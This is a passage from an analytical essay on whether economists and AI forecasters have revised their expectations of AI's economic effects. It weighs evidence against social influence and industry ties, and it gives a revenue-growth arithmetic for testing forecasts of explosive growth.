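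This was three months before the statement, so the statement can't have started the shift. The LEAP results also favor the evidence explanation, because superforecasters don't need the approval of senior economists, yet they raised their estimates of AI's importance over roughly the same period.

Prominent colleagues probably mattered more for what economists were willing to say. Nothing about AI changed between July 13 and July 15, yet the number of signers grew almost tenfold. People were responding to the statement and the names on it, though many were not economists and others may not have heard of it until it made the news. The growth somewhat resembles the "preference cascade" that Becker hopes for, but it doesn't imply that many signers had been hiding their opinions, because most of the profession could have agreed with this statement at little risk.

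Researchers could separate the two explanations by repeating an anonymous growth survey and comparing it with the Chicago panel, which publishes each member's vote by name. If only the panel's votes shifted after July, the statement would have changed what economists find respectable to say. New evidence would be the better explanation if the anonymous forecasts shifted with them.

Economists' ties to AI companies are a third possibility. Korinek was on leave at Anthropic when he helped organize the statement, and the chief economists of Anthropic and OpenAI signed it. The Economist's *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists* (2026) reported in June that the center of the field was moving away from universities and most academic economists seemed oddly uninterested in it. Economists at these companies see new models early and have access to data on how customers use them. They also work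 with colleagues who expect enormous change, and their employers benefit if others expect it too.

These ties don't explain why Acemoglu signed, since he opposes what the companies are trying to build. They also don't determine what an economist predicts, as McCrory's caution about unemployment shows. Someone like Korinek probably believed strongly in AI's importance before taking the job.

Economists moving into industry could also hide revisions. Suppose 30 of 100 academic economists expect very large effects from AI, and ten of the 30 leave for AI companies. The share among those who remain falls from 30 to 22 percent, although nobody has changed their mind. A poll of professors, like Chicago's, could then show no change even if some of them became more optimistic about growth. Following the same individuals, as LEAP does, avoids this problem.

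### Whether AI researchers revise when growth stays ordinary

People who forecast AI's abilities revise their views in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks people who have published several predictions of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. They mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two researchers behind the *AI 2027* scenario, made both of the later shifts. This is healthier than a drift in one direction, although reversing twice in three years suggests that forecasters may be overreacting to the latest models.

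These revisions respond to news about AI and concern when it will reach a certain level. They don't show whether AI researchers would revise their view of how such AI affects growth. In the two surveys with the same scenarios, AI experts' median forecast for the late 2040s was 3.0 percent both times, so they show no more sign of movement than economists do. Some executives have softened their predictions about jobs, but while facing voters and regulators worried about unemployment.

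Kokotajlo and Lifland's group has started to use some economic evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which slightly shortened the group's forecasts, uses AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up work. An earlier version of the group's model relied on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Revenue is a sensible choice because it can grow quickly for years before it noticeably affects GDP. If AI revenue is 0.1 percent of GDP and triples every year, it adds 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth in the first year and 0.6 in the second, even if all of it is extra output.

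Someone using this model is right not to change their views after a year or two of ordinary growth. But the same revenue would add 1.8 points in the third year and 5.4 in the fourth, so the model can't explain ordinary growth for much longer. AI researchers who expect explosive growth could make their forecasts much easier to test by stating in advance how many years of ordinary growth, after AI can do most remote work, would persuade them that bottlenecks are as strong as economists think.
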